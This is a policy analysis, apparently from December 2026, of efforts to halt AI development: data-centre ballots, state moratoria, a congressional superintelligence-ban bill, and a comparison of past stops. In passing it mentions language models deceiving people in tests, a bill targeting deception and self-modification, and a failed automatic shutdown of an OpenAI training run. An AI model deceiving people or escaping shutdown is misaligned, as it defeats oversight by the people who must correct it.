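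In Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer had proposed 11 buildings using 800 megawatts on a former General Motors site, at a cost of about $8 billion. A new rule requires a public vote before the city can sell, lease or approve development of the site for any project costing more than $450 million, including a car factory. Voters approved the rule by 16,779 to 9,932, according to PJ Media's *GM Left Janesville, but Voters Want a Say in What Comes Next* (2026). Here too the plan had already collapsed before the vote, because the council had let its agreement with the developer expire in June. In September the council had also adopted a 12-month moratorium, which the public-vote requirement will outlast.

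Harwood, North Dakota, the one town that sided with the industry, already had a data centre under construction. Its voters rejected a measure requiring independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects, by about 325 votes to 105. Applied Digital had begun building a 280-megawatt campus there in September 2025, about three weeks after residents learned of the plan, according to Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026). A councilman worried that the measure might lead the company to detach its land from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue. Residents of Ottawa and Janesville could vote for restrictions without losing a project that was about to bring them money.

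### Opposition to data centres and opposition to AI

Most of the complaints are about living near a data centre or sharing a grid with one. In a UMass Amherst poll reported by HPPR, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 11% supported one. Opponents blame data centres for higher electricity bills and strain on the grid, and object to noise, pollution, water use and the loss of farmland. In a Gallup poll reported by Slade and colleagues, 72% of respondents cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns. A researcher at Ohio Northern University found that worries about home electricity bills and an unreliable grid were about equally strong in Ohio's cities, suburbs and farming areas, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

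Opinion also moved unusually fast in Wisconsin, where the share of voters who thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 55% in October 2025 to 70% in February 2026. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School poll, told Urban Milwaukee that this was the biggest shift on any issue in the poll's 14 years (*Port Washington Passes Referendum On Data Center Deals*, 2026). He thought it helped that the issue was new, because the parties had not yet taken fixed positions.

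Some activists do object to AI itself. HPPR lists fears that it will replace workers, damage mental health and critical thinking, or kill everyone. It is hard to tell how many voters shared these fears. An NBC exit poll found that 56% called "AI and data centers" a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but that wording combines two subjects. Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, attributes the same 56% to data centres alone and warns that exit polls need careful interpretation.

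The restrictions suggest that AI was a secondary target. Jessica Christopher, who wrote Ottawa's ordinance, suggested putting 25-megawatt data centres in several Kansas towns so that no single one carried the whole burden. New York's order asks officials to consider making developers pay for grid improvements and clean power, but sets no conditions on the models those developers train. A developer that protected its neighbours' bills and water might satisfy much of this opposition, though that would not address the concerns of people who think the models are dangerous.

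### Jobs and tax revenue

The industry's case is strongest in places that have lost other employers or struggle to pay for public services. Port Washington, Wisconsin, is the site of a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle. Oracle promised more than 4,000 construction jobs, 1,000 permanent ones and $175 million for local infrastructure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Wisconsin Town Votes to Restrict Tax Incentives for OpenAI Data Center* (2026). The town's mayor, Ted Neitzke, says in Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) that he loses sleep over what would happen to the roads and the high school without development. An official in Coweta, Oklahoma, expected the school district to benefit most from data centres there.

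Harwood's mayor expects $1.65 million in taxes from Applied Digital by 2028. That is about $1,750 for each of the town's roughly 940 residents, which may help explain the vote.

Most of the jobs, though, end when construction does. If Oracle keeps its promise, each permanent job in Port Washington will have required $15 million of investment. States also give up revenue to attract these projects. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres has reached about $1.9 billion, and the state Senate proposed ending it. Building workers and the host town get most of the benefits, while higher electricity costs can reach customers across the region. In Kansas, the candidate for governor who promised a moratorium won even though the state's largest transit and railroad union and a local electricians' union opposed her, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrat Cindy Holscher wins Kansas governor's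 race amid datacenter backlash*.

### When a moratorium reduces computing capacity

A moratorium on permits can't reduce computing capacity until the first blocked data centre would have opened. The 280-megawatt Harwood campus gives a rough idea of how long that takes. Construction began in September 2025, and Thornton and Ford report in *US midterms* that the campus should reach full capacity in 2027, so the work should take 16 to 27 months.

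Suppose a developer wants to build a 300-megawatt data centre in New York. On 14 July 2026 its application is incomplete and it needs six more months to get a permit. Construction will take 24 months. Hochul's pause lasts exactly a year, and the department then resumes work on the application from where it stopped.

| | Without the pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Permit issued | January 2027 | January 2028 |
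| Data centre opens | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The pause does not affect the available computing power for the first 30 months after the order. From January 2029, capacity is 300 megawatts lower than it would have been, until the data centre opens a year later. At an illustrative 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 300 megawatts would run 150,000 chips. That is on the scale of the run behind Astra, so the pause could deprive a developer of enough capacity for a very large run in 2029.

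With the shortest build time Harwood suggests, the loss would begin in May 2028. If a large site was due to open in stages, the capacity of its first buildings could be lost sooner. But the applications New York paused were incomplete, and some may have been much more than six months from a permit, which would delay the loss. Total capacity would probably keep rising throughout, because exempted projects would continue to open.

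The Texas grid pause could take effect faster, because it blocks a later step. A finished data centre waiting only for ERCOT's permission to switch on loses computing time from the first day of the pause. But few of the projects in the queue can be that far along, and those already approved to connect were exempt.

Investors may react before any capacity is lost. Lenders can refuse to finance a site that might not get its permits, and the developer may then abandon it even if the moratorium ends on time. But owners of existing data centres face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents, as National Law Review points out. A moratorium can therefore benefit companies that built early, including some that voters were angry with.

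### Exempted projects and lawsuits

In April 2026, Port Washington's residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require the city to ask voters before creating a tax district worth more than $10 million to subsidise development. The OpenAI and Oracle campus that had angered residents had already been under construction for months, and TMJ4's *Port Washington voters pass referendum giving them a voice* reports that the vote did not affect it. The campus is designed to use 1.3 gigawatts, which a developer would need 52 separate sites to match under a limit like Ottawa's.

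State law often gives a developer vested rights, which protect a project from later rule changes once it has reached a certain stage. Lawmakers also have a practical reason to exempt such projects, because a company that has started building under a valid permit has a better claim for compensation than one that has only applied for one.

Much of the litigation over local votes concerns who has the right to decide. Business groups sued Port Washington before its referendum. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that the judge let the vote go ahead but warned that a court might later invalidate the result. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). Ottawa's residents won a similar dispute weeks before the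 election. The win allowed a ban onto the ballot, and more than 70% of voters supported it.

### Moving the project

Developers can get around a local restriction in several ways, and moving a short distance may be the easiest. Applied Digital first considered Fargo for its North Dakota campus, then switched to Harwood, ten miles away. In New York, Davis Polk advised clients to consider whether they could shrink a project below 50 megawatts. Abbott's August directive may not apply to projects in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

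Leaving the Texas queue is also fairly cheap. Most large users had to put up security of $50,000 a megawatt to enter ERCOT's study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 300-megawatt project, that is $15 million. Under August's draft rules, a developer that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only a fifth of the remainder. Losing the whole sum would cost it half a percent of the $3 billion price of the slightly smaller Harwood campus.

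Some developers can stay where they are and generate their own electricity. Chevron announced in the summer that it would build a gas plant in West Texas solely to power a Microsoft data centre, which would not need ERCOT's approval. This avoids straining the grid but can increase local air pollution, another of the opponents' main complaints. A pause on grid connections may therefore encourage data centres that the pause's supporters would like even less.

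Training can also happen far from a model's users, so a developer refused permission in the United States could build abroad if it found enough power and could get the chips. But the Uptime Institute notes that some cities abroad have imposed moratoria too, including Singapore and Amsterdam in 2019 and Dublin in 2021.

Relocation within the United States gets harder as more states adopt restrictions. Legislators across the country had filed more than 300 bills on data centres by July, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium that would have lasted until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Oregon has paused some permits. In Ohio, campaigners want to put a constitutional amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts on the 2027 ballot. They had about 150,000 signatures in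 mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

New governors could act sooner. The governors elected in Texas and Kansas have promised moratoria, and Ohio's has promised a conditional one. A developer turned away by one of these states in 2026 could still try the other two, but all three may have paused new projects by the spring of 2027.

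## A pause ordered by Congress: what the new majority could do from January 2027

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on the day that towns voted to limit data centres. Some of them want to pass a bill that would stop companies training advanced AI models until a new federal department has written safety rules. President Trump, who holds office until January 2029, opposes compulsory limits on AI, and Democrats have too few seats to override his veto. From January 2027 they can question AI companies under oath and bargain over government spending. They would need dozens of Republican votes to impose a pause before 2029, and the administration would then have to be willing to enforce a law it had tried to block.

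### What voters asked for

As of 1 December, the Democrats had at least 259 seats in the new House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 seats in the new Senate to the Republicans' 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The 56 include independents who sit with the Democrats, such as Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who wrote the Senate version of the pause bill.

They also cite the NBC exit poll, in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres mattered a lot to them, but somebody worried only about electricity bills could have given the same answer as somebody who wanted a pause. The local ballots are no clearer. Landes argues in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that those votes give lawmakers leverage over where data centres go and how companies pay for them, but don't show that voters agree on prohibiting frontier models.

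The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. She wanted both to top the party's agenda on its first day in power.

The party's leaders have not gone nearly that far. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, hasn't said whether he supports a joint House-Senate committee. Democrats are still arguing about who should hold the hearings, so they are probably a long way from voting on a pause.

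### What companies would have to stop

On 3 September, Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. He introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in the Senate on 23 September. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. In March, Sanders had introduced a separate bill to halt the construction of data centres (U.S. Senate, 2026).

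The September bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would cover any AI system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Until the pause ended, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. (Fine-tuning means giving a finished model some extra training for a particular job.)

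The threshold is low by the standards of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the pause would cover a training run half that size. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for recent hardware, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in 29 days. At $3 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $21 million. With 100,000 chips, fewer than OpenAI used for its largest run, reaching the threshold would take about three days.

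The pause would therefore affect many companies besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and could also affect organisations that have never trained a large model. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights it published in 2024. Read literally, the ban on fine-tuning would stop a hospital from adapting its own copy of that model to summarise medical notes. The head of the new department could adjust the threshold each year, but only after the department had been set up.

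An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, uses a threshold ten times as high. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days, and would fine developers that didn't comply at least $1 million a day. The programme would be less drastic than a pause, and the government could start it sooner because it would not have to create a department first.

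Customers could apparently keep using the models already on sale, and Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI. But developers could not retrain those models during the pause, even to fix a dangerous flaw, unless Congress added an exception for repairs. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 in June with a separate, smaller classifier, and that kind of fix might still be legal.

### The permanent ban

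The ban's scope depends on how Congress defines superintelligence, and the sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. That definition might have outlawed Astra, which OpenAI released on the day Sanders announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, or AI that can reason about as well as a person. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds people in most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

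Even under the narrower definition, the ban could affect existing models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Researchers have already seen language models deceive people in tests. Regulators who applied the deception clause strictly might have to withdraw models that the pause would leave in service.

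A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, would enforce all this. Developers would have to submit their plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Unlike the Fable 5 shutdown, this would be permanent, because nobody can restore a model once every copy of its weights is gone.

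A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and give up its charter.

The sponsors argue that the companies can't be left to decide when to stop, because they have admitted they are losing control of their products. Several employees of AI companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, endorsed the bill in statements to the Associated Press, published in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz thinks the most likely outcome of the current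 course is an existential catastrophe.

In its September announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also claimed that no company had taken meaningful steps to honour its promises to stop. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had already paused some of its training. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, which the bill would not let it do.

### Who decides when the pause ends

The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened 60 days after Congress created it in November 2002, but it took over 22 existing agencies and their employees. A department of AI would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay very well. Federal agencies also normally have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before adopting it, which often takes a year or more. A pause of less than a year therefore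 seems unlikely if the department does the work properly.

Congress would set the conditions for ending the pause, but the president would have most of the control over when they were met, because the president nominates the head of a department and directs its work. A president who disliked the pause could hire quickly, issue undemanding rules and declare the conditions met. One who wanted it to continue could leave posts empty.

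### Counting the votes

Neither version of the bill had left committee when the Democrats won the election. Like all pending bills, both will lapse when this Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce them under new numbers. That takes a day at most, and it lets them change the threshold or the definitions before looking for more support.

The table shows how many Republicans the bill would need at each stage if every member voted and every Democrat supported it.

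| Stage | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 |

The 60-vote stage exists because Senate rules let a minority prolong debate on most bills indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster. A majority can change those rules, as it already has for nominations. If 51 of the 56 Democrats agreed to do so for this bill, they could pass the pause without any Republicans. But they have little reason to abolish the filibuster for it while Trump is president, because he would veto the bill and they would have given up a protection they will want the next time Republicans control the Senate.

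Overriding the veto would take about a quarter of the Senate's Republicans and more than a sixth of those in the House, even if every Democrat voted to override. Each Democrat who voted no would have to be replaced by another Republican. If ten Democratic senators opposed the bill, it would need 21 of the 44 Republicans. Some Democrats probably would oppose it, because it goes much further than the other AI bills before Congress. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and wants Congress to act on superintelligence, told Roll Call that he preferred "a more measured approach".

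Some Republicans want more control over AI. Josh Hawley, who opened the Senate investigation of OpenAI, is a sponsor of S. 2938. Nathaniel Moran of Texas is one of three leaders of a new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. There may be enough such Republicans to get a testing or reporting law past a filibuster. But supporting a testing law is much easier for a Republican than voting to override a Republican president's veto of a pause, and nobody has named 42 Republicans who would do that.

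Unless Congress overrides a veto, a compulsory pause is unlikely before the next president takes office on 20 January 2029, 809 days after the midterms. South Korea's 205-day delay was shorter because its president fell from power.

### What Democrats can do alone

A committee doesn't need the president's signature to hold a hearing or issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, joked on election night about how many subpoenas there would be. The new committees first have to appoint members and adopt rules, so the first subpoenas could go out in January or February.

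Outsiders could not verify the voluntary pauses of 2026, but a congressional committee could investigate them. It could demand the records showing which jobs were running on OpenAI's chips in August and September, and question the staff who hesitated to stop the run on 20 September. If another company announces a pause in 2027, Congress could check it in the same way.

Companies can delay, though. When a witness refuses to cooperate, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to Trump. Congress can also sue, which may take months or years. Most companies negotiate rather than refuse, because they don't want to look as if they have something to hide. Congress also has other investigations to spend time on. Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, the administration's approval of chip sales to China, data centres, and government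 surveillance.

Hearings could still cause a developer to stop something. Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit 50 days after a newspaper article, and a committee can obtain documents that a newspaper can't. But a company that pauses because of damaging testimony can resume when attention fades.

The Senate majority can also refuse to confirm Trump's nominees, including future heads of the departments that buy AI or control its export, and he can't veto that refusal. Democrats could demand concessions in return for their votes, although presidents often fill such posts with acting officials.

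### Using bills the president needs

Trump can veto a standalone pause bill without losing anything he wants. If Congress put the pause in a bill that funds the government, a veto would also block spending he wants. Congress used a defence funding law in 2003 to end the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness programme over the administration's objections. Its only override of a Trump veto in his first term was also on a defence bill, the annual policy act for 2021.

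The outgoing Congress is already using this year's defence policy bill to legislate on AI. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers in both parties want to add limits on chip exports, with support from Jeffries and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson. One proposal would permanently ban China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The issue gained momentum only after a scandal.

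The new majority's first opportunity depends on whether the old Congress finishes the year's budget. The stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December. If Congress passes another that runs into 2027, Democrats will help write the remaining spending laws in their first months in charge. If it finishes the budget in December, they will probably have to wait for the spending laws that should take effect on 1 October 2027. The next defence policy act would normally follow that December.

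Congress could then ban agencies from spending money on models from any developer that hid safety incidents or refused outside inspection. Trump's administration would find this ban harder to ignore than a rule about private companies, because federal employees who knowingly spend money without legal authority can be prosecuted. But the ban would not stop private sales or training.

Congress could also attach the pause itself to a spending law. Republicans could filibuster that law as well, and Trump could veto it. Either might close much of the government, and voters might blame Democrats for the shutdown. President Bush gave up only a small research programme in 2003, while Democrats would be asking Trump to give up a policy he considers essential to national power. A budget procedure called reconciliation avoids the filibuster, but it covers only taxes and spending and also requires the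 president's signature. Congress might use it to tax very large training runs, but could hardly use it to ban them.

Narrower demands have a better chance. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not accepted the changes, so even these may be too much for some of the Republicans she needs. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, would go further and give the government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That would provide a firmer legal basis for the power used in the Fable 5 shutdown, though Trump's administration would decide when to use it.

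### A ban the president did not enforce

Even if Democrats found 42 Republicans, the law would still depend on an administration that had opposed it. The recent history of TikTok shows that an administration can decline to enforce a law.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 270 days. Otherwise app stores and hosting companies would have to stop supporting the app or face fines of up to $5,000 per user. Supporters attached the law to a foreign aid package, and President Biden signed it on 24 April. ByteDance challenged it, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline.

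TikTok went offline in the United States on the night of 18 January 2025 and returned the next day, after Trump promised to delay the ban. On 20 January, his first day back in office, he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then extended the delay repeatedly, although the law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. Americans used the app on nearly all of the 368 days between the deadline and 22 January 2026, when ByteDance transferred the American business to a joint venture and kept a stake of just under 20%.

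Before Trump intervened, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores because the possible fines under the law were enormous. They restored it on 13 February 2025, after the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law, assured them that they would not be liable.

A pause on AI training would have the same weakness, since the proposed department and the Justice Department would both answer to the president. The weakness might even be greater, because Trump would have openly opposed a pause passed over his veto, whereas large majorities in both parties voted for the TikTok law and a president signed it.

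Prison sentences might make AI developers more cautious than Apple and Google were. Prosecutors generally have five years to charge a federal crime, so Trump's successor could prosecute an executive in 2029 for a training run in 2027. A promise by Trump's attorney general not to prosecute would not bind the next attorney general. Trump could pardon the executive before leaving office, but relying on that would be a considerable risk. Some companies would probably stop training while others carried on, which would put the most law-abiding developers at a disadvantage.

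Congress could reduce the problem by letting states enforce the pause in court. Democrats have just won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas, and the new attorneys general could sue without Trump's permission. The bill would have to authorize these suits explicitly, which would give wavering Republicans another reason to vote against it.

### The race with China

Trump mainly argues against slowing down because the United States is in a race. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", that America was far ahead of China, and that he intended to keep it there. He uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so he and Sanders often mean different things by it. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that he also rejected any "globalist scheme to control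 AI". His Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring developers to get a licence before they release a model, and the pause bill would impose a requirement close to that.

There is a serious argument against the United States pausing alone, because Congress cannot stop training in China. If advanced AI gives a country a lasting military advantage, the side that pauses might never recover its position, and it would have less influence over how others use the technology. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

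Trump's claim that the United States is far ahead somewhat weakens his argument, because a country with a large lead could lose part of it and still be ahead. But the lead is probably too short for the pause that Sanders and Casar propose. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest open models, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind the frontier. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, they would overtake American developers well before a year-long pause ended.

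Chinese developers might not keep up their pace during an American pause, because they learn partly from American models and many want American-designed chips that they can't easily replace. Stricter export controls would therefore reduce the ground the United States loses to China during a pause. The administration has sometimes loosened those controls instead. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May it had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped. Those approvals are hard to reconcile with the view that the winner of the AI race wins everything.

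Sanders and Casar's more basic reply is that the United States gains nothing by building a superintelligent system first if no country could control it. This is persuasive to anyone who already thinks loss of control is likely. Someone who thinks it unlikely, and fears Chinese power more, could accept the reasoning and still prefer to race.

Both might accept a limit that applied to China as well as the United States. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a ban on superintelligence with Xi Jinping, China's president, who visited Washington that week. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Steinhauser, who did not endorse the pause, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

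Whether such a deal would work depends partly on what inspectors could detect. A run on 100,000 chips needs about 200 megawatts at 2 kilowatts a chip, and a site that size is hard to hide from satellites. The bill's threshold would be much harder to police, because a developer could reach it in a month with 10,000 chips and 20 megawatts. Many of the towns that voted in November would allow a data centre to use more power than that. Inspectors would also need access to a large site's records to tell whether it was training a new model or answering customers' questions. An agreement with China would probably need a higher threshold than the one in the bill.

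The bill would make American companies stop first, while the new department and the State Department sought agreements abroad. Congress could instead delay the pause until China accepted matching limits and inspections. That would answer the objection that the United States would be stopping alone, and it might win the votes of some of the Republicans the bill needs. But the start of the pause would then depend on Xi and on the president, who conducts the negotiations.

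## What made reversal fast or slow across the cases

Congress has not voted on the pause bill, so that case has no times to compare yet. In the other cases, the decision took between a day and ten months, and carrying it out took between a few hours and ten months. Some cases had more than one stop, so the table lists each stop separately. Texas, for example, ended its pause on permits while its pause on grid connections continued. Entries are current as of the start of December 2026.

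| Stop | Who decided | What stopped | Decision time | Stopping time | Substitution | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Public access to a hosted model | About 1 day | Under 5 hours | Nearly complete, except for some security work | No, 18 days |
| Claude in the US military, 2026 | President and defence secretary | Use on military systems | 3 days from the ultimatum | 213 to 220 days | Other companies' models | So far; court case pending |
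| OpenAI's first pause, 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | At most 15 days | Unknown | Smaller runs continued | No, 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's second pause, 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | At most 5 days | Unknown; under 3 hours for one run | Rivals kept training | No, 6 to 11 days |
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Google | Supply of image-recognition models | At most 3 months | 9 or 10 months | Palantir and others | About 7 years |
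| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | Some cloud and AI services | 50 days | Unknown, probably very short | Unit reportedly moved its data first | Unknown |
| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | US Congress | Research funding | 314 days | 1 day for new money | Partial, in intelligence agencies | Yes for the public programme |
| AI textbooks, 2025 | South Korea's Assembly | Official textbook status | 231 days from the first vote | No end date; use halved in a term | Printed textbooks | So far; court cases pending |
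| New York permits, 2026 | Governor | State permits for large new sites | 40 days from the Legislature's vote | Same day | Unknown | So far |
| Texas permits, 2026 | Governor | Environmental permits | Unknown | Several weeks | Unknown | No, 8 weeks |
| Texas grid, 2026 | Governor and grid operator | New connections for large sites | Unknown | Same day | Some sites generate their own power | In force in late November |
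| Ottawa, Kansas, 2026 | Voters | New sites above 25 megawatts | About 6 months | Immediate for new sites | Unknown | Too early to say |
| Pause bill | Congress and president | Large training runs | Pending | Pending | Pending | Pending |

Some of these times depend on whom the order bound. Trump's order of 27 February bound federal agencies, but National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised contractors soon afterwards that they were not yet contractually required to stop using Claude. For contractors, the decision came later, so the time from decision to stop was correspondingly shorter.

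The features that speed up a decision to stop are probably different from the ones that speed up the stop itself. Trump ordered Claude out of the military three days after Hegseth's ultimatum, but the removal took about seven months. Congress took more than ten months to ban Total Information Awareness (TIA) after it became controversial, then cut off new money in a day.

Having few veto points is the only one of the seven features tested here that mainly speeds the decision to stop. Control of the switch, a ready substitute and shallow integration mainly speed the stop itself. Capital and legal claims, secrecy and competition have more effect on how much stops and for how long.

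### Few veto points

South Korea is the clearest comparison because the same Assembly passed nearly the same law twice. The veto and the wait for a new president account for 205 of the 231 days. By the second vote, the textbooks had also spent a term in classrooms and most pupils had ignored them, but the Assembly had a majority for the change from the start. By contrast, nobody could veto Lutnick's letter about Fable 5, and he signed it about a day after Amazon's complaint.

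Google and Microsoft needed no outside approval either, yet they took longer to decide than New York's governor. Microsoft had to find out what its customer was doing, and Google's managers had to choose between their staff and a customer they had worked hard to win. A deadline can partly make up for having many veto points. TIA's opponents needed the approval of both chambers and the president, and they got it by a predictable date because the ban was in a defence funding bill.

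Decisions that one person can make quickly also tend to be easier to undo. Lutnick lifted the Fable 5 controls after 18 days, Abbott let permits resume after eight weeks, and OpenAI restarted most of its paused training within two weeks. Restoring the Korean textbooks' status or repealing Ottawa's limit would take another vote. But Google stayed away from classified work for about seven years, even though it could have returned at any time.

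### One actor controls the switch

Anthropic and its cloud partners could refuse every request to Fable 5, so one letter was enough to cut off customers worldwide. The Texas grid operator could likewise stop approving connections on the day Abbott asked. In South Korea, each school decided whether to keep using the AI textbooks, and about half of the schools using them in the spring were still using them in the autumn.

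The Pentagon falls between these cases. Hegseth could give orders to everyone in the department, but many commanders and contractors had to carry them out, and the Air Force took eleven weeks just to issue its own version.

Central control doesn't help if the people who have it are slow to use it. Google alone decided what it supplied to Maven, but its stop was the slowest in the table because it chose to let the contract run out. When OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed on 20 September, the staff who could have ended the run were unsure whether they should. In Texas, the environmental regulator went on issuing some construction permits for weeks after Abbott's order, until campaigners noticed. The OpenAI and Texas delays were accidents that a rehearsal might have prevented.

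### A substitute is ready

Of these cases, the February order against Anthropic comes closest to an experiment, because it covered civilian and military users of Claude at once. The State Department moved its chatbot to an OpenAI model within days. Civilian offices generally already had permission to use a rival model, whereas the military's classified networks had almost no alternative to Claude.

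Contractors differed in the same way. According to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the arms maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Lockheed had reason to sound untroubled in front of its largest customer, but having several suppliers would make the change easier.

Substitutes matter less when nobody is yet using what is being stopped. OpenAI could pause a training run without offering customers another model, and New York could stop issuing permits without finding developers another site.

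A ready substitute can also make a removal nearly pointless for people who object to the activity itself. State Department staff kept using a chatbot, and military analysts kept using language models to find targets. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir runs Maven and wants the change to look painless, but if Sankar is right, the military changed suppliers without losing any capability.

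The Pentagon was making Maven more permanent while it removed Claude. Feinberg ordered Maven's promotion to a programme of record on 9 March. That same day, according to CBS News, senior military leaders received the memo telling them to remove Claude. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) reported that Maven was still using Claude to analyse its data.

When a South Korean class dropped its AI textbook, it went back to a printed one and so stopped using AI for that purpose, at least until somebody introduced another product. Opponents of a particular use of AI have more to gain from a reversal when the work can go back to people or paper.

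### The system is built into daily or classified work

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the seven months showed these systems are "not just plug and play". According to the BBC's sources, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline, Pentagon employees kept using Claude, including the powerful Mythos models, throughout the dispute. They apparently relied on it no less while they waited for a replacement.

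Claude's military users had connected it to other software, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run in the same place. Daily use alone doesn't explain the delay, because State Department staff presumably used their chatbot daily too. Official adoption is an even worse guide to how long reversal takes. Thousands of Korean schools had signed up for AI textbooks, but most of their pupils never opened them, so the schools had little to undo.

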